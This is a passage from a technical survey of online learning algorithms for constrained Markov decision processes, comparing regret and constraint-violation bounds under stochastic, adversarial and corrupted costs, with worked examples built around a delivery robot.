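*Online Learning in CMDPs* (Stradi, Germano and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to CMDPs and removed the need to know ρ. Its algorithm, PDGD-OPS, is a primal-dual method with full feedback. After each episode, it updates the policy with a gradient step and moves to the nearest occupancy measure consistent with the transition data. It then changes the multiplier λ in proportion to the expected cost of the policy it planned.

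Earlier methods used ρ to cap the Lagrange multiplier, because the learning errors grow with it and could otherwise dominate the bound. PDGD-OPS only keeps the multiplier below K^(1/4). It relies instead on both updates having small regret over every interval of consecutive episodes, not just over the whole run.

Bernasconi and colleagues show with an example why small regret over the whole run isn't enough. Divide the run into thirds. Action 1 never earns anything and always costs −ρ. Actions 2 and 3 cost 0 in the first two thirds and ρ in the last. Action 3 earns 1 per episode in the first third, action 2 earns 1 in the second, and neither earns anything in the last. (The printed example sets the final cost at 1, but the proof uses ρ.)

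Suppose the learner takes action 3 in the first third and action 2 from then on. The price is 0 until the last third, when it rises to 1/ρ. After accounting for the price, the learner gains K/3 in each of the first two thirds and loses K/3 in the last, for a total of K/3. Always taking action 1 would also have given K/3, so the learner has zero regret. The price player also has zero regret. Yet the violation is ρK/3, because the learner kept taking action 2 when the costs rose, and its early gains offset the resulting loss. Over the last third alone, the learner's regret is 2K/3, so an algorithm with small regret on every interval could not behave this way.

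The same property bounds the Lagrange multiplier. If the multiplier stayed large for a long time, the policy with margin ρ would do much better than any unsafe policy over that period, so the learner would have to move towards safer policies and the multiplier would fall. With one constraint, Stradi and colleagues prove that the multiplier in PDGD-OPS never exceeds 20H²/ρ². PDGD-OPS then has regret of order √K times this bound for stochastic costs, and weak violation of the same order for both kinds of costs.

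For adversarial costs, the theorem gives the fraction as ρ/(1 + ρ), although ρ is the margin over a whole episode. This fraction exceeds the cap when H > 1. With H = 10 and ρ = 1, the fraction would be 50% instead of 9%. The successor paper restates the result with ρ/(H + ρ).

### The same guarantees with bandit feedback

That successor is *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024). Its algorithm, PDB-PS, needs only bandit feedback. It also makes a separate small update in each state instead of projecting onto the set of occupancy measures, which requires solving a convex problem in every episode.

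In each state, the learner multiplies the weight of every action by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the action's estimated loss grows. It estimates losses as SV-OPS does, but uses the total loss observed from that point on. A bonus favours state-action pairs whose estimates are still uncertain. The learner updates the Lagrange multiplier using the cost along the observed path, since it doesn't see the policy's expected cost.

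After each update, the learner also mixes a fraction 1/K of uniformly random play into the policy. This keeps every action's probability above 1/(KA), so the learner can quickly return to an action that did badly for a long time when conditions change. The mixing gives the algorithm small regret on every interval. Stradi and colleagues write that nobody had shown such a guarantee before for adversarial MDPs with bandit feedback.

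With one constraint, the Lagrange multiplier stays below 112H²/ρ². The bounds otherwise have the same form as those for PDGD-OPS, limiting weak violation and guaranteeing a fraction ρ/(H + ρ) of the average benchmark's reward. PDB-PS also guarantees regret and weak violation of order √K/ρ² against the every-episode benchmark. This doesn't conflict with the two-coin example, which rules out such a guarantee only for strong violation.

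Both algorithms need a fairly large margin for their √K bounds. They cap the Lagrange multiplier at K^(1/4), and the bound on the multiplier must be below that cap. With one constraint, this requires at least the following numbers of episodes.

| Margin ρ | PDGD-OPS | PDB-PS |
|---|---|---|
| H, the largest possible | 160,000 | 157 million |
| H/2 | 41 million | 40 billion |
| H/10 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

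In shorter runs, both algorithms still have regret and weak violation of order K^(3/4) if costs are stochastic. If costs are adversarial, PDGD-OPS has no guarantee on reward, but PDB-PS has regret of order K^(3/4) against the every-episode benchmark and weak violation of the same order. The mixture argument implies that its α-regret is also of order K^(3/4), which the paper doesn't mention. These shorter-run guarantees are more relevant for most applications, since few learners will run for 157 million episodes.

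### WC-OPS: estimates that forget

*Beyond Slater's Condition* (Stradi and colleagues, revised July 2026) presents WC-OPS (Weighted Constrained Optimistic Policy Search). Like SV-OPS, this algorithm chooses only among policies that are safe under optimistic cost estimates. It does not use a Lagrange multiplier. The approach comes from *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2024), which covers problems without states.

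The new part is how the estimates change. Each time the learner visits a pair, it updates the estimate to

(1 − β) · old estimate + β · observed cost, with β = (1 + Γ)/N,

where N is the number of visits so far. The number Γ is 0 as long as the learner's total observed cost is below a threshold of order HS√(At) after t episodes. The estimate is then the plain average of all observations, which is the best choice for stochastic costs. Above the threshold, Γ grows with the excess, up to a limit, and recent observations count for more.

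Suppose a pair costs −1 on each of its first 10,000 visits and +1 after that. A plain average would need another 10,000 visits to reach 0, so the learner could keep treating the pair as safe for that long. With β = 0.1, the estimate is above 0 after seven visits.

The violation bound follows from the update rule. On each visit, the difference between the observed cost and the old estimate equals the change in the estimate divided by β. Apart from the confidence widths, the learner plays only policies with an estimated cost of at most 0, so violation comes from costs that exceed their estimates. Each estimate stays between −1 and 1, so a pair with constant β contributes at most 2/β. For a plain average, β is 1/N and the bound is a useless 2N. Above the threshold, β is at least of order 1/√N, so the contribution is at most of order √N.

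With adversarial costs, WC-OPS has weak violation of order HS√(AK), even if no policy satisfies the constraints with slack (Slater's condition). Its α-regret against the best unconstrained policy is of order HS²√(AK), without the 1/ρ² factor in the bounds for primal-dual methods. With stochastic costs, its ordinary regret and strong violation are of order √K, again without requiring Slater's condition.

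The constant ρ is the smallest slack at any state-action pair that the safe policy visits, in any episode, and α = ρ/(1 + ρ). This proof requires slack at every pair, not just in the policy's total cost, because estimates for different pairs can reflect different episodes. Suppose a policy visits two pairs that cost 0.5 and −0.7 in odd episodes and the reverse in even ones. Its total cost is always −0.2. But if the estimates mostly reflect recent observations, and the learner last saw the first pair in an odd episode and the second in an even one, both estimates are close to 0.5 and the policy looks unsafe. This cannot happen if every pair has slack in every episode, because any weighted average of a pair's observed costs then has slack too.

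The robot's margin is 0 under this definition, since both actions at the depot cost exactly 0, so the theorem's guarantee on reward is empty. However, the proof also covers policies that visit only pairs with a cost of at most 0 in every episode. These policies stay in the allowed set throughout, so WC-OPS has √K regret against the best of them. For the robot, that is the deterministic safe policy, which earns 1.5 per episode, or 88% of the average benchmark's 1.7.

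The printed formula for β needs a correction. If the learner first visits a pair when Γ is already positive, β is greater than 1, and the estimate is not the weighted average of observed costs that the proof assumes. Capping β at 1 fixes this and seems to leave the rest of the proof intact. The cap changes nothing for stochastic costs, because Γ is then 0 with high probability.

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for the size of the problem.

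| | PDGD-OPS | PDB-PS | WC-OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Full | Bandit | Bandit |
| Regret, stochastic costs | √K/ρ² or K^(3/4) | √K/ρ² or K^(3/4) | √K |
| Violation, stochastic costs | Same rates, weak | Same rates, weak | √K, strong |
| Fraction kept, adversarial costs | ρ/(H + ρ) | ρ/(H + ρ) | ρ/(1 + ρ), with ρ at the worst pair |
| Violation, adversarial costs | √K/ρ², weak | √K/ρ² or K^(3/4), weak | √K, weak |
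| Slater's condition | For adversarial costs and √K rates | For √K rates | Only for the fraction kept |

None of the three algorithms controls strong violation when costs are adversarial. With full feedback, the algorithms for the every-episode benchmark do control it, and they keep the same fraction of the reward, ρ/(H + ρ). PDGD-OPS therefore offers little advantage over them when feedback is full and the costs are known to be adversarial. With bandit feedback, the two-coin example shows that a learner with sublinear strong violation can keep at most ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward, even against the every-episode benchmark.

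### The WC-OPS experiments

Stradi and colleagues tested WC-OPS in small artificial CMDPs, with about ten runs per experiment. For stochastic costs, they compared it with two algorithms by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, OptCMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP. WC-OPS had similar regret to OptCMDP and less than OptPrimalDual-CMDP. Its violation was clearly lower than that of both algorithms in one experiment and about the same in another. When the rewards were adversarial and the costs stochastic, WC-OPS had less regret than OptCMDP and similar violation.

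For the fully adversarial case, a second learning algorithm generated the rewards and costs in response to the learner's policies. The only baseline was a greedy method that uses averages without confidence widths and has no guarantees. WC-OPS had much lower α-regret but about the same violation.

The violations may be similar because WC-OPS also used plain averages throughout the experiments. The threshold for its recency weighting is 21HS√(2At ln(2mK²SA/δ)), with m constraints and failure probability δ. With three states, two actions, one constraint, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, as in the experiments, this threshold exceeds the largest possible total cost for roughly the first 550,000 episodes. The weighting therefore had no effect unless the experiments were very long or used smaller constants. If it had none, the advantage of WC-OPS in α-regret would come from its policy update rather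 than the weights.

The experiments don't include PDB-PS. Comparing against it would have been more informative, because it uses the same feedback and WC-OPS improves on its bounds.

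## What if the costs drift only slightly from a fixed average?

If the costs stay close to one fixed cost function, a learner can perform nearly as well as the best policy that need only be safe on average. Regret and strong violation are of order √K + C, up to logarithmic factors, where the corruption C is the total deviation of the costs from the fixed function. This holds even with bandit feedback and unknown transitions. If C is proportional to K, the bound is linear in K and guarantees nothing, which the theorem of Mannor and colleagues shows is unavoidable.

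### Measuring the drift

Suppose the costs in episode k come from a distribution with mean d̄ₖ, and an adversary may change this distribution between episodes. The corruption of the costs is

C = min over d of Σₖ ‖d̄ₖ − d‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all state-action pairs. For each pair, the best-fitting fixed cost is the median of its mean costs.

Driving fast in the crowded lobby costs the delivery robot 1 when the lobby contains people and 0 when it contains only luggage. If it contains only luggage on 100 days out of 10,000, the best fixed cost is 1 and C is 100. If it contains only luggage every second day, every fixed cost between 0 and 1 gives the same total distance, and C is 5,000, or K/2.

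Stochastic costs have C = 0, however noisy they are, because C depends only on their means. The order of the episodes doesn't matter, so 100 luggage days in a row add as much to C as 100 scattered ones. But C sums the shifts over all state-action pairs, even those that no good policy visits, so a shift of 0.01 at each of 500 pairs adds 5 to C in a single episode.

### Wider confidence intervals

*Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* (NeurIPS 2025) gives an algorithm called NS-SOPS (non-stationary safe optimistic policy search) for a learner that knows C, the larger of the reward corruption and the cost corruption. NS-SOPS uses optimistic estimates, as for stochastic costs, but with wider confidence intervals. Before each episode, it does the following:

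1. It averages the rewards and costs observed so far at each state-action pair.
2. For a pair with n visits, it sets the width to √(ln(2mKSA/δ)/(2n)) + C/n + C/K, or to 1 if that is smaller.
3. It adds the width to the estimated reward and subtracts it from the estimated cost.
4. It solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that appear safe, and plays that policy.

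The first term of the width covers random noise, as before. The second covers the worst case, in which all the corruption fell on the learner's n visits. The third covers the difference between the best-fitting fixed costs and the average costs over all episodes. Those average costs determine whether a policy is safe on average. With six state-action pairs, K = 10,000, C = 100 and δ = 0.05, the width is 1 after 100 visits, about 0.2 after 1,000 and about 0.05 after 10,000.

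The best policy that is safe on average therefore stays in the allowed set with high probability. Adding up the noise terms gives order √K again, while the terms C/n add up to about C ln K for each pair, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K is about ln K. Regret and strong violation are both of order

HS√(AK) + SA·C·ln K.

The factor SA appears because the learner doesn't know which state-action pairs the adversary corrupted, so it has to allow for the full C at every pair. This makes the bound much weaker than a literal √K + C. With ten steps, 100 states, five actions and a million episodes, the second term is about 6,900C, which exceeds the largest possible violation of ten million once C is above about 1,450, or 0.15% of K.

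If the learner's guess of C is too high, the guess replaces C in both bounds. If the guess is too low, the violation bound still holds, but the allowed set may exclude the best policy. For example, oil on the floor early in the run could make driving fast in the empty lobby look dangerous. A robot with narrow intervals would then mostly avoid driving fast there, and could take a long time to discover that the floor was clean again.

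### When the learner doesn't know C

A second algorithm, Lag-FTRL, runs one copy of NS-SOPS for each of the guesses 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about K, which makes 20 copies for a million episodes. In each episode, it picks a copy at random according to the copies' current weights, plays that copy's policy and passes the observations to that copy alone. It then scores that copy by adding the reward the copy missed to a penalty for its estimated violation, and shifts weight towards copies with low scores.

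The penalty is necessary because a copy with a high guess allows unsafe policies, which may earn more than the benchmark. Stradi and colleagues set it at (Hm + 1)/ρ per unit of violation. Like the penalty in CPD-PO, it outweighs anything a policy could gain by exceeding the limit.

Lag-FTRL can't observe the positive part of a policy's expected cost under bandit feedback, so it estimates that part from the copy's average costs and planned occupancy measure. The error in this estimate depends on C, so the estimate would be useless for costs like those in the two-coin example.

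A copy that Lag-FTRL rarely picks gets little data, so it learns slowly and might score badly. To compensate, Lag-FTRL gives a copy a bonus whenever its weight falls to a new low. It also keeps every weight at or above 1/K.

With one constraint, the bounds are about H times those for known C, ignoring logarithms and a term that barely grows with K. Unlike NS-SOPS, Lag-FTRL requires Slater's condition for the average costs and a known lower bound on ρ. The printed bounds treat ρ as a constant, but the regret bound in the proof includes the penalty and so grows as 1/ρ.

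Lag-FTRL is unnecessary if the corruption C is expected to be small. With a fixed guess of √K for C, NS-SOPS keeps both regret and violation of order √K whenever the true C is at most √K. Running several copies of it, as Lag-FTRL does, helps only when C is larger.

### Letting the rewards change freely

Because C counts changes in rewards as corruption, it can be proportional to K when an adversary chooses the rewards, even if costs come from a fixed distribution. The bounds for NS-SOPS are then linear in K, while SV-OPS achieves √K.

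*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, from February 2026, solves this for problems with a single state. C now counts only changes in costs, and the rewards may be fully adversarial. With full feedback on costs, the learner doesn't need to know C or run several copies of an algorithm. Its confidence intervals account for noise but not for corruption.

After t episodes, the average benchmark may then appear to exceed the limit by up to 2C/t. But suppose another policy has margin ρ in every episode. A mixture that gives the benchmark weight

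α = ρ/(ρ + 2C/t)

still appears safe. With C = 100 and ρ = 0.2, this weight is 0.5 after 1,000 episodes, 0.91 after 10,000 and 0.99 after 100,000. The mixture appears only in the proof, so the learner doesn't have to calculate it.

The learner must track this mixture as the mixture approaches the benchmark. In the proof, the mixture changes only when the number of episodes doubles, which happens about 20 times in a million episodes. The learner also takes a small fraction of its actions at random, which lets it adapt after each change. In episode t, the mixture earns at most 2C/(ρt) less than the benchmark, and these shortfalls add up to at most order C log K/ρ. Regret is therefore of order √K + C/ρ and strong violation of order √K + C, up to logarithms. Bandit feedback on rewards doesn't change these rates.

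Bandit feedback on costs is harder to handle, because the error for each action is then C/n instead of C/t. Adversarial rewards can draw the learner away from actions that the benchmark uses, so n may stay small for those actions. The paper's algorithm therefore starts by playing every action K^β times. Ignoring ρ, for β of at least 1/2, its regret is of order K^β + C·K^(1−β) and its strong violation is of order K^β + C. For a million episodes and C = 100, setting β = 1/2 gives a regret bound of about 101,000 and a violation bound of 1,100. Raising β to 3/4 lowers the regret bound to about 35,000 but raises the violation bound to about 32,000.

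Here too, a fixed guess for C does at least as well as the algorithm with initial exploration. The paper also describes a simpler algorithm for known C, which adds C/n + C/K to the widths and needs no exploration. If it uses K^β as the guess, its regret and violation are of order K^β whenever C is at most K^β. If C is larger, the regret bound for the algorithm with exploration exceeds K, so it guarantees nothing. In the example with C = 100, a guess of √K lowers the regret bound from order 100,000 to order 1,000.

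This also affects the paper's conjecture that bandit feedback makes the rates worse. Under the conjecture, if C is of order √K and a learner has violation of order √K in one environment, its regret in another must be of order K^(1/2+a) for some constant a > 0. The fixed guess √K contradicts this, up to a logarithm in the violation bound. If bandit feedback does make the rates worse, it does so only when C is larger than √K and the learner doesn't know C.

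### Why the bound must grow with C

Stradi and colleagues justify the linear term with a theorem by Mannor and colleagues, which covers only the case where C is proportional to K. A shorter version of the two-world example covers smaller values of C. The safe action always has reward 0 and cost 0. The risky action is as follows, for some c of at most K/4.

| Episodes | Reward | Cost in world I | Cost in world II |
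|---|---|---|---|
| First c | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Next c | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best fixed cost for the risky action is 0, so C = 2c in both worlds. In world I, always taking the risky action is safe on average and earns c. By the same calculation as in the longer example, regret in world I and violation in world II add up to at least c, so the larger of the two is at least c/2 = C/4.

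For K = 1,000,000 episodes and c = 5,000, the lower bound c/2 is 2,500, which is more than √K = 1,000. Like the longer example, this one covers full feedback and weak violation. If the safe action costs −ρ instead of 0, the larger of regret and strong violation is still at least c/(2 + ρ). Regret of order √K is also unavoidable, so the rate √K + C is optimal up to logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

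### Large corruption with a safe policy

Learning can still be possible when C is large. If the crowded lobby contains luggage every second day, C is K/2 and the guarantee for NS-SOPS is vacuous. But the every-episode benchmark still earns 1.6 per episode, and with full feedback OMDPD achieves the usual √K rates against it.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose all six of the robot's costs rise by 0.2 on a single day. Every policy exceeds the limit on that day, so the every-episode benchmark doesn't exist and OMDPD has no guarantee. The corruption increases by only 1.2, which hardly affects the bounds for NS-SOPS.

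So neither type of guarantee implies the other. Where both apply, corruption bounds use the more demanding average benchmark and also control strong violation under bandit feedback.

### Counting changes between episodes

Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let the rewards, costs and transition probabilities all change between episodes. Their total variation B adds up these changes and the changes in the optimal policy, which can be large even when the costs barely move. The learner must know B or an upper bound on it.

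The benchmark may also change from episode to episode, to the best policy that is safe in that episode. This changing benchmark is harder to match than the average benchmark if the lobby contains people in the first half of the run and luggage in the second, because it earns 1.8 per episode on average and the average benchmark earns 1.7. It is easier to match in world I of the example above, where it earns 0 and the average benchmark earns c.

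If some policy satisfies the constraints by a known margin γ in every episode, the algorithm of Ding and Lavaei has regret and weak violation of order K^(2/3)B^(1/3)/γ. It discards its old estimates at regular intervals, since data from a different environment can be misleading. Without a margin, it can achieve K^(3/4)B^(1/3) for both, but this requires knowing how much the costs and transitions vary within each interval.

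The table compares the two measures for the robot over a million episodes when only the cost of driving fast in the crowded lobby changes. It leaves out constants, logarithms, the margin and factors that depend on the problem's size.

| Cost of driving fast in the crowd | C | B | √K + C | K^(2/3)B^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on 100 scattered days, otherwise 1 | 100 | 520 | 1,100 | 80,000 |
| Rises steadily from 0.8 to 1 | 50,000 | 0.3 | 51,000 | 6,700 |
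| 1 in the first half, 0 in the second | 500,000 | 2.6 | 501,000 | 14,000 |
| Alternates between 1 and 0 | 500,000 | 2,600,000 | 501,000 | 1,400,000 |

The corruption bound suits environments that return to normal after rare disturbances, while the variation bound suits slow drift and occasional lasting changes. The bounds aren't directly comparable because they use different benchmarks and only the corruption bound covers strong violation.

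*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of benchmark but doesn't estimate the transitions. Its algorithm restarts every K^0.6/B^(2/3) episodes, or about every 4,000 for a million episodes and B = 1. It uses a slightly stricter limit than the real one, which gives zero weak violation in long runs. Regret is of order K^(4/5)B^(1/3) if the learner knows B. If it doesn't, a second learning algorithm chooses how often to restart, and regret rises to order K^(8/9)B^(1/3).

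The runs would have to be extremely long. The theorem for known B requires K to be at least (16√(SAH⁶ι³)/γ)⁵, where γ is the margin and ι is 128 times a logarithm that grows with K. Even for the robot, with three states, two actions, two steps and a margin of 0.2, that is about 10⁴⁷ episodes.

### Balancing the costs over a window

*Cautious Regret Minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark that must be safe on average over every window of W episodes. Its algorithm, COLD, weights the rewards by V and penalizes violation more heavily as the constraint total grows. For V between W and K, COLD has regret of order WK/V + √K and weak violation of order √(VK).

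A larger V lowers the regret bound and raises the violation bound. The two bounds balance at W^(1/3)K^(2/3), the rate from the earlier comparison of benchmarks. For weekly windows and a million rounds, this happens at V = 366, where each bound is about 19,000, ignoring constants. With V = 10,000, the regret bound falls to about 1,700 and the violation bound rises to 100,000. Neither bound depends on C, so both can be sublinear even when C is proportional to K.

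However, a longer window doesn't always improve the benchmark. Liakopoulos and colleagues describe an advertiser with a budget of 10 per round, whose cost per unit of investment is 10, 0 and 8 in three successive rounds. The largest affordable fixed investment is 1 with one-round windows, 2 with two-round windows and 5/3 with a three-round window. Still, one-round windows are always the most restrictive. In simulated advertising, the benchmark with one-round windows fell short of the average benchmark by as much as 85%.

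For a single budget, *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* divides the run into windows of W rounds and lets the benchmark use a different policy in each, as long as it keeps to that window's share of the budget. If the ratio of reward to cost is bounded, the best possible regret is of order K/√W + √(WK), up to logarithms. Short windows are difficult because the learner has to find a new policy more often, and long ones because the benchmark can spend more unevenly. The bound is lowest at W = √K, where it is of order K^(3/4).
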